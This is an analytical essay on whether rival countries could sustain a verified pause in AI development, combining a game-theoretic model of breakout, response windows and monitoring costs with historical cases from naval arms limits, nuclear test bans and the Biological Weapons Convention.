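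Now suppose both sides pause AI development but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, and in the example compute (computing power) doubles every six months. Because four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same distance to cover as one that starts on the first day, but has four times the research capacity. Its catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74 before either side breaks the agreement. The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

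### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and expects half the control, worth 2, if both make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and the same method gives the payoffs for the other outcomes.

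| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring changes it by giving the leader a chance to respond. If inspectors find the breakout within the response window, the leader restarts, because waiting would give it only 0.6, and both countries get 1. If they don't find it in time, the cheating country gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5, the payoff from keeping to the pause.

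A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. If inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average and the window is *w* months, that chance is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than its gain from cooperating instead of racing, which is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

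| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Gan calls this the critical window. In month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

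Gan's agreement sets a low standard of safety. At the point where cheating stops being worthwhile, a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even on the first day, with both countries spending as much as they were willing to, inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. A government that insisted on better than even odds of catching a breakout in time would therefore never sign. The agreement depends on the rival concluding that cheating isn't worthwhile, and a government that wants to be prepared may not be willing to rest its safety on the rival's judgment.

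### What makes the agreement last longer

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
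| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

The latest breakout in the model comes at 31.8 months, because the pause is due to end after 36 months and a later breakout would not have time to succeed.

For each month the leader would need to restart its work, the agreement can last about four months less. Preparedness clearly helps restraint here, because a leader that keeps its researchers together and its data centres ready can wait longer for good evidence and needs less monitoring. The model doesn't count how much the same readiness would help a follower that cheats, since it already assumes the follower can start a secret programme at full speed.

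Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research makes the pause more valuable without changing the response window. By default, Gan assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to keep up, the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applied to the game, this reduction raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. Inspectors would also have to check the safety work, but the agreement still lasts longer if this adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

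If the follower has as much compute as the leader but keeps its six-month lag, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because its own research doesn't slow as it gets closer. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the usual monitoring cost, the two could begin an agreement, but by Gan's formula it would last only until about month 5. If the rivals are also equally capable, any breakout puts the cheat ahead immediately, so how long an agreement can last depends on how large a lead the cheat needs to win. An agreement can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but no agreement is possible if six months is enough.

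### Slowing one country while its rival races

In Gan's model, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer make the world more dangerous when a rival is racing and there is no agreement. One is a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the chance of catastrophe below a limit. Another requires companies to do their research with models that are several months old. With no rival, the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule requiring older models cuts it to 68%.

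| Rule in the leader's country | Catastrophe, if the first to finish ends the danger | Catastrophe, if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models only | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The ceiling and the older models slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so two dangerous programmes run at the same time for longer. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole period.

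The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source for several of Gan's numbers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a risk ceiling as the ideal rule because a ceiling slows development late, when time is most valuable and the AI itself can help with safety research. But the proposal would relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling stays fixed as the follower gains on the leader.

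The finding also assumes that whichever country finishes first makes both safe, perhaps by intervening against the other's programme, as in the first column of the table. If the follower's programme instead remains dangerous until it finishes too, the ceiling no longer does any harm, and the older-models rule helps slightly. Catastrophe is then likely in nearly every case unless the follower also becomes safer. Even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% under the original assumption.

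### What depends on the assumptions

If the gap is frozen while research capacity keeps growing, the catch-up time must fall towards zero. A fixed budget for monitoring will eventually be too small, whatever the other numbers are. Rivals who rely less on diffusion leave each other less time. These results follow from the model's structure, but the dates depend on numbers that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe "for the sake of example", and its figures for the lead and the catch-up time are rough judgments. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is just as hypothetical.

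Some of these inputs matter little. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1, and the 75% isn't used in the main calculation, where the game uses milder risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. An agreement can fail because a race looks too dangerous to resume or too safe to be worth stopping. When Gan puts the scenario's own risks into the game, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather go on waiting than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually lowers the risk, making cooperation possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

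The model also counts it as a defeat if the follower overtakes the leader at the frozen level. In the main example, a leader that waited out all 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research is slow, and it would stop benefiting from diffusion once it was ahead. The time until the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

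Both models assume that the two sides would prefer a verifiable agreement to an open race. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that whether adversaries will negotiate at all has to be settled before how to enforce a particular agreement, and draws on research into why they do or don't. If a government prefers to race, better inspection won't lead it to negotiate.

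### If inspection exposes secrets

In Gan's model, monitoring costs money but reveals nothing that a rival could exploit. Coe and Vaynman instead treat monitoring as free, because they suspect that its expense is rarely large enough to prevent a deal, and they model the harm done when it exposes useful information to a rival. Inspecting real AI laboratories would probably both cost money and expose such information.

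The simplest way to combine them is to add a security cost proportional to monitoring. In Gan's example, an agreement can begin only if monitoring costs less than 47 per unit, and resources already account for 27 of that. A security cost of 20 per unit, about three quarters of the resource cost, would therefore be enough to prevent any agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests instead that inspection has a fixed limit, above which it reveals too much regardless of what it costs. The monitoring that Gan's agreement needs rises from 0.032 findings a month at the start to 0.067 in month 24. If anything above 0.045 revealed too much, the agreement would end at about month 12, and cheaper inspectors would not extend it. The monitoring needed would become too revealing during the pause even if it had been acceptable when the parties signed.

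Inspection could also speed up the follower, because inspectors might take the leader's methods home with them. This would increase diffusion, and by Gan's equations, doubling diffusion would cut the initial catch-up time from 12 months to about nine. The leader has more to lose from inspection, so it may be the first to refuse it. The AI Futures Project accepts that open research would leak secrets, but thinks the United States could tolerate this more easily in an international slowdown than in a domestic one.

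Better-designed inspection can reduce the problem, as the missile sensor did. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied, though Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt the inspector's neutrality. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI auditor's memory could be wiped after each visit, but both countries would still have to trust the auditor and whoever built it.

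### Whether a limit on compute would stop the clock

Gan treats the growth of compute as a given and lists this as a limitation. If the agreement also froze each side's compute on the first day, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months by the same equations. A freeze in month 12 would hold it at about 10.4 months. A freeze in month 24 would be too late, because the catch-up time would settle at about 6.6 months, just below the critical window. Freezing compute would also leave fewer idle chips to use in a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, a danger that the AI Futures Project raises about international pauses. But a freeze would be expensive, since the same chips serve paying customers.

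Chip supply is probably easier to monitor than research. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a monitoring system would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. Old or smuggled chips are harder to track, and inspectors would have to find quite small stocks of them. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is so weak that 1.7% of the leader's compute would match it. A hidden stock worth another 5% of the leader's compute would double the follower's research capacity, as much as a year of normal growth would, and cut its catch-up time under a freeze from about 15 months to about ten.

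Research can also become more efficient without new chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 innovations used to train the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, which suggests that a freeze would constrain this kind of work more over time. But Barnett doubts that limits on compute would be enough on their own. If researchers kept finding innovations that needed less compute, a secret programme could do more each year with the chips it already had, and the response window would keep shrinking, though more slowly.

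## Naval limits and nuclear test bans

The major naval powers limited their battleships from 1922 to 1936, and the nuclear powers have restrained their weapons tests, with interruptions, since 1958. Governments tried to stay prepared under these limits by writing clauses that let them exceed a limit in an emergency, exempting some kinds of military work, and promising to keep laboratories ready.

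### The naval bargain of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were still adding to their battle fleets. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes how the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921. He proposed that the powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many they already had, and fix the ratio between their fleets. Five powers signed a treaty the following February. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gives these ceilings in tons:

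| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain could build two and France and Italy a few, but no country could start any others until November 1931. The three largest navies had to strip their surplus ships of guns, ammunition and range-finders within six months and finish disposing of them within 18. After that, a country that wanted to exceed the limits had to build new battleships, which took years.

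Japan's ceiling was 60% of America's, and Japanese strategists doubted this was enough to win a battle in the Pacific. Navy Minister Tomosaburo Kato therefore demanded a freeze on fortifications and naval bases. Under the resulting clause, the United States could not strengthen its bases on Pacific islands west of Hawaii, Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong, and Japan could not strengthen Formosa or several other island groups. Hawaii was exempt, as was Singapore, which lies west of the treaty's line.

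The freeze gave the defender an advantage of the kind Jervis describes. An American fleet that crossed the Pacific would have no nearby base for repairs and supplies, so a smaller Japanese fleet could hope to defeat it near Japan. Distance also protected the United States from Japan, but it did not protect the Philippines, then an American possession. Some retired American officers complained that the navy could no longer defend the islands.

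The treaty also contained what amounts to a defence exemption. A country could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing battleship to protect it against aircraft and submarines, but in most cases it could not change the ship's main guns or side armour. It could strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime to carry guns of up to six inches. In a war that affected its naval defence, it could suspend most of its obligations. Any party could end the treaty from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice.

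The parties had no inspectors, but they told one another when they authorised, began and completed each new ship, and gave its size. This arrangement fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation that outsiders could watch battleships being built. But ships are easier to count than to weigh, and some Italian and Japanese cruisers were well above their 10,000-ton limit.

### Cruisers and the release clause of 1930

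The 1922 treaty capped the size of individual cruisers but not their number, and it left destroyers and submarines almost unrestricted. Competition moved to these types of ship. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* reports that France and Japan used them to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Britain had parity with the United States in battleships but laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage in the following years as the American and Japanese navies combined. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) describes this pattern as typical of arms control, which shifts competition into areas that the agreement doesn't control.

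A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit these ships. The governments tried again in London in 1930, when the Depression was straining their budgets. The resulting treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and set totals for the smaller ships of the three largest navies.

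| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength, both in these smaller ships overall and in heavy cruisers. The compromise gave it 69.75% overall. The United States also agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, so that Japan would have about 72% of American strength in that category in 1935 and a declining share afterward.

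France and Italy did not accept these totals, and Germany and the Soviet Union had not signed at all. The three parties therefore added a release clause, then known as the escalator clause. If a party judged that an outsider's new ships endangered its security, it could exceed its limits after telling the others by how much and why. It did not need their consent, but they could then make a proportionate increase in the same category.

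Britain invoked the clause in July 1936, a decision Time attributed to the navy Hitler was building. The United States responded by keeping 40,000 tons of old destroyers "very reluctantly", according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. Japan also claimed an increase, but it did not have enough old destroyers, so it proposed to keep submarines instead, and the Americans objected. In December Japan formally claimed 15,598 tons of submarines, according to Papers Past's *British and Japanese Naval Policy*, while Britain kept five light cruisers.

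The quarrel was over ageing ships in the last months of the treaty, and it did the parties little harm. But it shows that a release clause aimed at an outsider can unsettle the balance between the parties even when none of them has cheated. Germany's navy was a problem for Britain in Europe, but because the clause allowed proportionate increases, Japan ended up with a larger submarine fleet in the Pacific.

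### Why Japan left

The U.S. Naval Institute traces Japan's departure to a struggle inside the Japanese navy that began when Japan accepted the 60% ratio. Cheating by other countries was not the reason. Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, who led the opponents, said that day that war with America had started. In 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi overruled him with the Emperor's help, arguing that refusing the treaty would start an arms race Japan could not win. Six weeks after Hamaguchi secured final approval for the treaty, an attacker shot him, and he later died of his wounds. Kato's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of positions of influence.

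In December 1934, Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, as Arms Control Wonk (2012) recounts. At the next London conference, it demanded equality with the United States and Britain. They refused, and Japan's delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

Fear of being unready was part of this. A Japanese admiral who expected to fight the American fleet had reason to care whether he had 60% or 70% of its strength. But equality was also a matter of status, and by the mid-1930s governments saw spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. The fear extended beyond Japan. Before the treaties lapsed, President Franklin Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than 100 ships and 1,000 aircraft. The American and British governments were convinced they could win an arms race and did little to save the agreement.

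Inspection and release clauses cannot remove a preference for racing. Hamaguchi arguably judged Japan's interest better than Kato did, since the 60% limit also held back a country with far greater resources than Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* agrees that Japan gained strategically from the treaties, although its naval leaders thought otherwise.

### The release clause in 1938

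The United States, Britain and France went on without Japan. Their treaty of March 1936, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the limits on total tonnage and restricted only the size and guns of each ship. Battleships still could not exceed 35,000 tons, and their guns could be no larger than 14 inches if Japan agreed, or 16 inches if it did not. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and give the details of each ship at least four months before starting to build it.

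The treaty had a more careful release clause than the 1930 treaty. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above the limits, a party could propose to exceed them, stating how far and why. All the parties then had to consult and try to keep the departures small, and none could go ahead until three months had passed. Another clause let a party change its building programme for the year if its circumstances changed, but other parties' construction within the limits did not count as such a change.

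Britain tried to keep Japan within the limits even though Japan was outside the treaty. A telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian describes a British plan to ask Tokyo to accept 14-inch guns and to avoid any action that would lead other powers to invoke the release clause and bring down "the whole Treaty system". Japan refused the gun limit.

By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building oversized battleships, and one British member of parliament asked about ships of 43,000 tons. According to Hansard (1938), the record of parliamentary debates, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden replied that the three governments had told Japan on 5 February that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were false. Eden confirmed that Japan declined a week later.

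In its note, quoted in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, the Japanese government objected that silence was no proof of oversized ships, and offered to discuss limits on total tonnage. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported a franker reason from Japanese naval circles, who considered secrecy indispensable for a country with the weaker navy. This is the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Japan's refusal to disclose its plans backfired, because it led its rivals to prepare for the worst.

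The United States gave formal notice at the start of April, and on 30 June the three governments signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, the First Lord of the Admiralty told parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest limit the three governments could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the present. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day.

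The clause did much of what its drafters intended. It let the parties respond to a threat lawfully, and they raised one limit instead of abandoning all of them. But they were responding to a rumour that understated what Japan was building. The battleship *Yamato*, begun in November 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. She entered service in December 1941. The first American battleship built to the new limit, the *Iowa*, followed in early 1943.

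Detection failed and the response came too late, so Japan's breakout gave it a lead in battleships. The lead did Japan little good because battleships had stopped being decisive. The *Yamato* never won an important battle, and American carrier aircraft sank her in April 1945.

### Whether the limits left navies unready

Critics of arms control have long blamed the naval treaties for America's poor preparation before the Second World War. Arms Control Wonk notes that opponents of nuclear agreements later drew heavily on this argument. Costlow argues more generally that existing agreements can discourage decisions a country needs to make to strengthen deterrence.

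For years the United States built less than the treaties allowed, so the limits themselves were not what kept its navy small. In the 1920s, Congress authorised eight large cruisers and paid for only two. It is harder to dismiss the looser claim that an agreement can reduce preparedness by making politicians less willing to pay for it, even where the text permits the spending. The U.S. Naval Institute suggests that President Calvin Coolidge may have held back on cruisers because he hoped another conference would limit them. The United States also reacted slowly after Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

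According to Pearlman's (2010) review of *Agents of Innovation*, the historian John Kuehn argues that the limits made the American navy stronger. Because the navy could not build battleships, it put money and imagination into submarines and aircraft carriers, which had more room to improve. It also designed ships with longer range and built floating dry docks, since it could not fortify its western islands. By the Second World War, it could defeat Japan in the western Pacific without permanent bases there.

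Pearlman thinks that Kuehn proves this "hands down", which is too generous. Nobody can observe the fleet that America would have built without a treaty. Japan worked under the same kind of limits, and in Kuehn's account it stayed attached to the idea of one great battle between battleships. So the limits alone did not produce the innovation. Kuehn credits the General Board, a committee of senior officers that was unusually open to new ideas. (The contrast with Japan is also less sharp than the review suggests, since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with carriers.)

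Both sides can be partly right, because they mean different kinds of readiness. The fortification clause left American islands in the western Pacific exposed in 1941, and the adaptation that Kuehn describes helped win the war over the next four years. A country that could survive early losses and outbuild its enemy could accept this trade, but it would have been a bad one for a country that might lose everything in the first months.

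### A test moratorium without inspectors

Nuclear testing made the problem of readiness more acute because nuclear weapons were still improving quickly. In August 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs concluded in Geneva that a worldwide network of about 170 control posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then began to negotiate a ban and stopped testing while they talked. The Soviet Union's last tests before the pause were in early November.

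The moratorium consisted of separate national statements. It had no inspectors, no agreed duration after the first year, and no rule about preparing for new tests. New data from American underground tests suggested that the proposed detection network would miss more explosions than the scientists had thought, and the negotiations stalled over inspection. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, held its first test in February 1960.

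On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. In about two months it exploded dozens of weapons, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest ever. A series of that size needed long preparation, which the Soviet government had carried out during the moratorium.

The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later, but its main series in the atmosphere did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet one. The delay arose partly because the United States was less ready to start, and partly because President John F. Kennedy hoped to avoid atmospheric tests and did not announce them until March. Better instruments for detecting explosions would not have shortened the delay, since the Soviet Union had announced its tests.

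In that announcement, on 2 March 1962, Kennedy argued that readiness and a moratorium were incompatible. A free society, he said, could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". This is the third premise of the argument against slowing down, and Kennedy was speaking from recent experience. The people who know how to resume work quickly leave if they have nothing to do.

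The episode is weaker evidence for the second premise. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1961, and the Soviet tests did not remove the American ability to retaliate. American officials felt surprised and deceived, and the Soviet Union learned things from its tests that the Americans did not yet know. But the surprise did not threaten American survival, and within two years Kennedy signed a test ban treaty.

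### How safeguards helped a partial ban through the Senate

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. The treaty banned the kinds of tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and it required no inspections. Talks on a comprehensive ban had failed over inspection, because the United States wanted seven visits a year to suspicious sites and the Soviet Union offered at most three.

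The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, still worried about being caught unprepared again. They made their support conditional on four safeguards:

- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern nuclear laboratories, with programmes that would attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and of monitoring Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

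These conditions addressed almost every point in the 1961 complaint. Kennedy committed to them in writing before the vote, and Senator Henry Jackson, who had pressed for such assurances, voted for the treaty. The Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September 1963.

The treaty received 14 more votes than it needed. Nobody can say how many senators would have voted no without the safeguards, and public worry about radioactive fallout also helped the treaty. Open opposition from the Joint Chiefs would probably have made approval much harder.

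The safeguards also determined what the 1963 treaty achieved. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two thirds of their nuclear tests after 1963, nearly all underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop either side from designing new weapons. The underground testing that kept the laboratories ready was largely the same work that a stricter ban would have stopped. The parties accepted restraint partly because they gave up so little, so the treaty gives only limited support to the idea that preparedness can make restraint safer.

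### The comprehensive ban and its substitute for testing

The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in 1990 and the United States in September 1992. When President Bill Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, he attached six safeguards modelled on those of 1963. These again included commitments to maintain the laboratories, the ability to resume testing, and the means of monitoring other countries, along with a separate commitment to improve intelligence.

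The important change was that Clinton promised to replace underground testing with stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of ageing warheads to keep existing weapons reliable. He also said that if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer vouch for a type of weapon critical to the nuclear deterrent, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

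This time the safeguards did not win enough votes. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but in October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, short of the two thirds needed for approval. Opponents argued that a rival could hide very small explosions, and that nobody yet knew whether stewardship could replace testing. Party politics also mattered, as only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and both parties' leaders had arranged the vote at short notice after a long quarrel over whether to hold one.

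Still, the difference between the two sets of safeguards probably mattered. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs could rely on underground testing, which they knew worked, whereas senators in 1999 had to trust a scientific programme whose hardest years lay ahead. A substitute for the forbidden work is more persuasive once it has a record, but a government may need to accept the limit before that record exists.

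The United States continued to refrain from explosive tests anyway. Since the 1990s, its weapons laboratories have repeatedly reported that they could maintain the arsenal without them. This is the better example of preparedness supporting restraint, because the work that kept the country prepared was different from the work that stopped. But stewardship only preserves existing warheads, and it cannot fully replace testing for a country that wants radically new ones.

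Restraint on nuclear testing has come under more strain since 2023, when Russia withdrew its ratification of the comprehensive test ban treaty and said it would test only if the United States did. In October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Vladimir Putin still told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Each government described its step as a response to what the other might do.

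In February 2026, an American official accused China of secretly conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it. The head of the organisation that runs the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty said that it had not detected an event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The network had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, but those were much larger. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but only once it is in force. In 2026 it still lacked some of the ratifications it needed, including that of the United States.

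### The cases compared

| | Naval treaties, 1922–1936 | Test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Partial ban, from 1963 | Comprehensive ban, signed 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties limited | Number and size of battleships, later also of smaller ships | All nuclear tests | Tests in the air, in space and under water | All nuclear explosions |
| How visible violations were | Numbers were easy to see, exact sizes were not | Large tests were visible, preparations and small underground tests less so | Highly visible without inspectors | Visible except for very small explosions |
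| What preparedness the limit allowed | Protective refits, unlimited ship types, release clauses | Anything short of a test, with no agreed programme | Underground tests, laboratories, readiness to resume | Simulation, laboratories, readiness to resume |
| What ended or preserved the limit | Japan came to prefer a race | The Soviet Union resumed after secret preparation | Both sides kept an outlet for testing | No treaty in force, but the United States kept refraining after 1999 |

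None of these agreements ended because a party secretly broke a limit. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal, and the Soviet Union announced its tests before holding them. But both concealed their plans for the time after the limits ended. An inspector looking only for forbidden ships or explosions would miss this kind of preparation, which the parties had not agreed to restrict.

Preparedness protected the limits best when it gave people useful work that differed from the limited activity. Stockpile stewardship came close to doing this. Building unrestricted cruisers and testing underground also kept navies and laboratories busy, but countries continued to compete through that work. Merely promising to be ready was the weakest arrangement, as Kennedy complained.

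Navies also had more time to respond than Gan's model assumes for AI. A battleship took about four years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies a real chance to respond, even if they used it badly. The response window in Gan's model starts at a year and shrinks during the pause, so notice periods and three-month consultations would take up a much larger share of it.

These few cases cannot show how often fear of being unready prevents or destroys agreements. They are famous because governments reached agreements, so they leave out rivals who never negotiated. They are also not independent, because the drafters of each naval treaty were correcting the previous one, and the Joint Chiefs designed the 1963 safeguards with the moratorium in mind. The technology, the leaders and relations between the powers all changed between any two columns of the table, so the comparison cannot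 isolate the effect of a safeguard or a release clause. In each case, the parties accepted limits on battleships or tests while they still had large fleets or nuclear arsenals to fall back on, and they may have taken the risk only for that reason.

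## The biological weapons ban and pauses in virus research

A battleship is recognisably a weapon, and instruments on another continent can detect a large nuclear test. Biological weapons work rarely gives such clear signs. A laboratory making a vaccine may grow the same germ as one making a weapon, and a government preparing to defend against an attack may have to study how it would work. Peaceful states therefore often cannot draw Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive measures. This makes biology the hardest field in which to separate preparedness from the work that an agreement limits.

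### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Almost any germ can be used in medicine as well as war, so the drafters defined the ban by purpose. Each party promises in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", according to the text reproduced by NTI, a group focused on threats from weapons of mass destruction. Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes masks and detectors. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

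The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that whether an agent is banned depends on its type, its quantity and the justification for having it. One laboratory may therefore lawfully hold a sample that would be illegal in another. Article I also doesn't mention research, so governments can disagree about where permitted study ends and forbidden development begins.

This defence exemption, which permitted protective work that the agreement would otherwise forbid, made the ban easier for the United States to accept. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, but he kept a defensive programme. His directive even allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological weapons where the country needed it to work out its defences. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in December 1974. The United States also had nuclear weapons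 to deter a biological attack, so it could do without biological ones.

The treaty has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The parties later agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, but nobody checks these, and many governments do not file them. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets and would still miss cheats. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe here, because a weapons laboratory can be small and a legitimate laboratory has many secrets to protect.

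### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took charge of the treaty's documents. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while working on weapons. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The programme expanded work begun decades earlier, and the senior officials in charge knew that the treaty forbade it.

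Fear of falling behind was one of their reasons. In the early 1970s, leading Soviet biologists persuaded the government that genetic engineering would transform biological weapons and that the West was ahead in the science. Many officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that double agents had passed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

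Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and concluded that no such programme existed. By his account, his superiors wanted him to report the opposite. If he was right, some officials wanted to preserve the belief that the Americans were cheating, whatever the evidence, because it justified the Soviet programme. A secret arsenal was also a poor defence, because it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. Both fear and the ambitions of the scientists and officers who ran the Soviet programme help explain why it grew.

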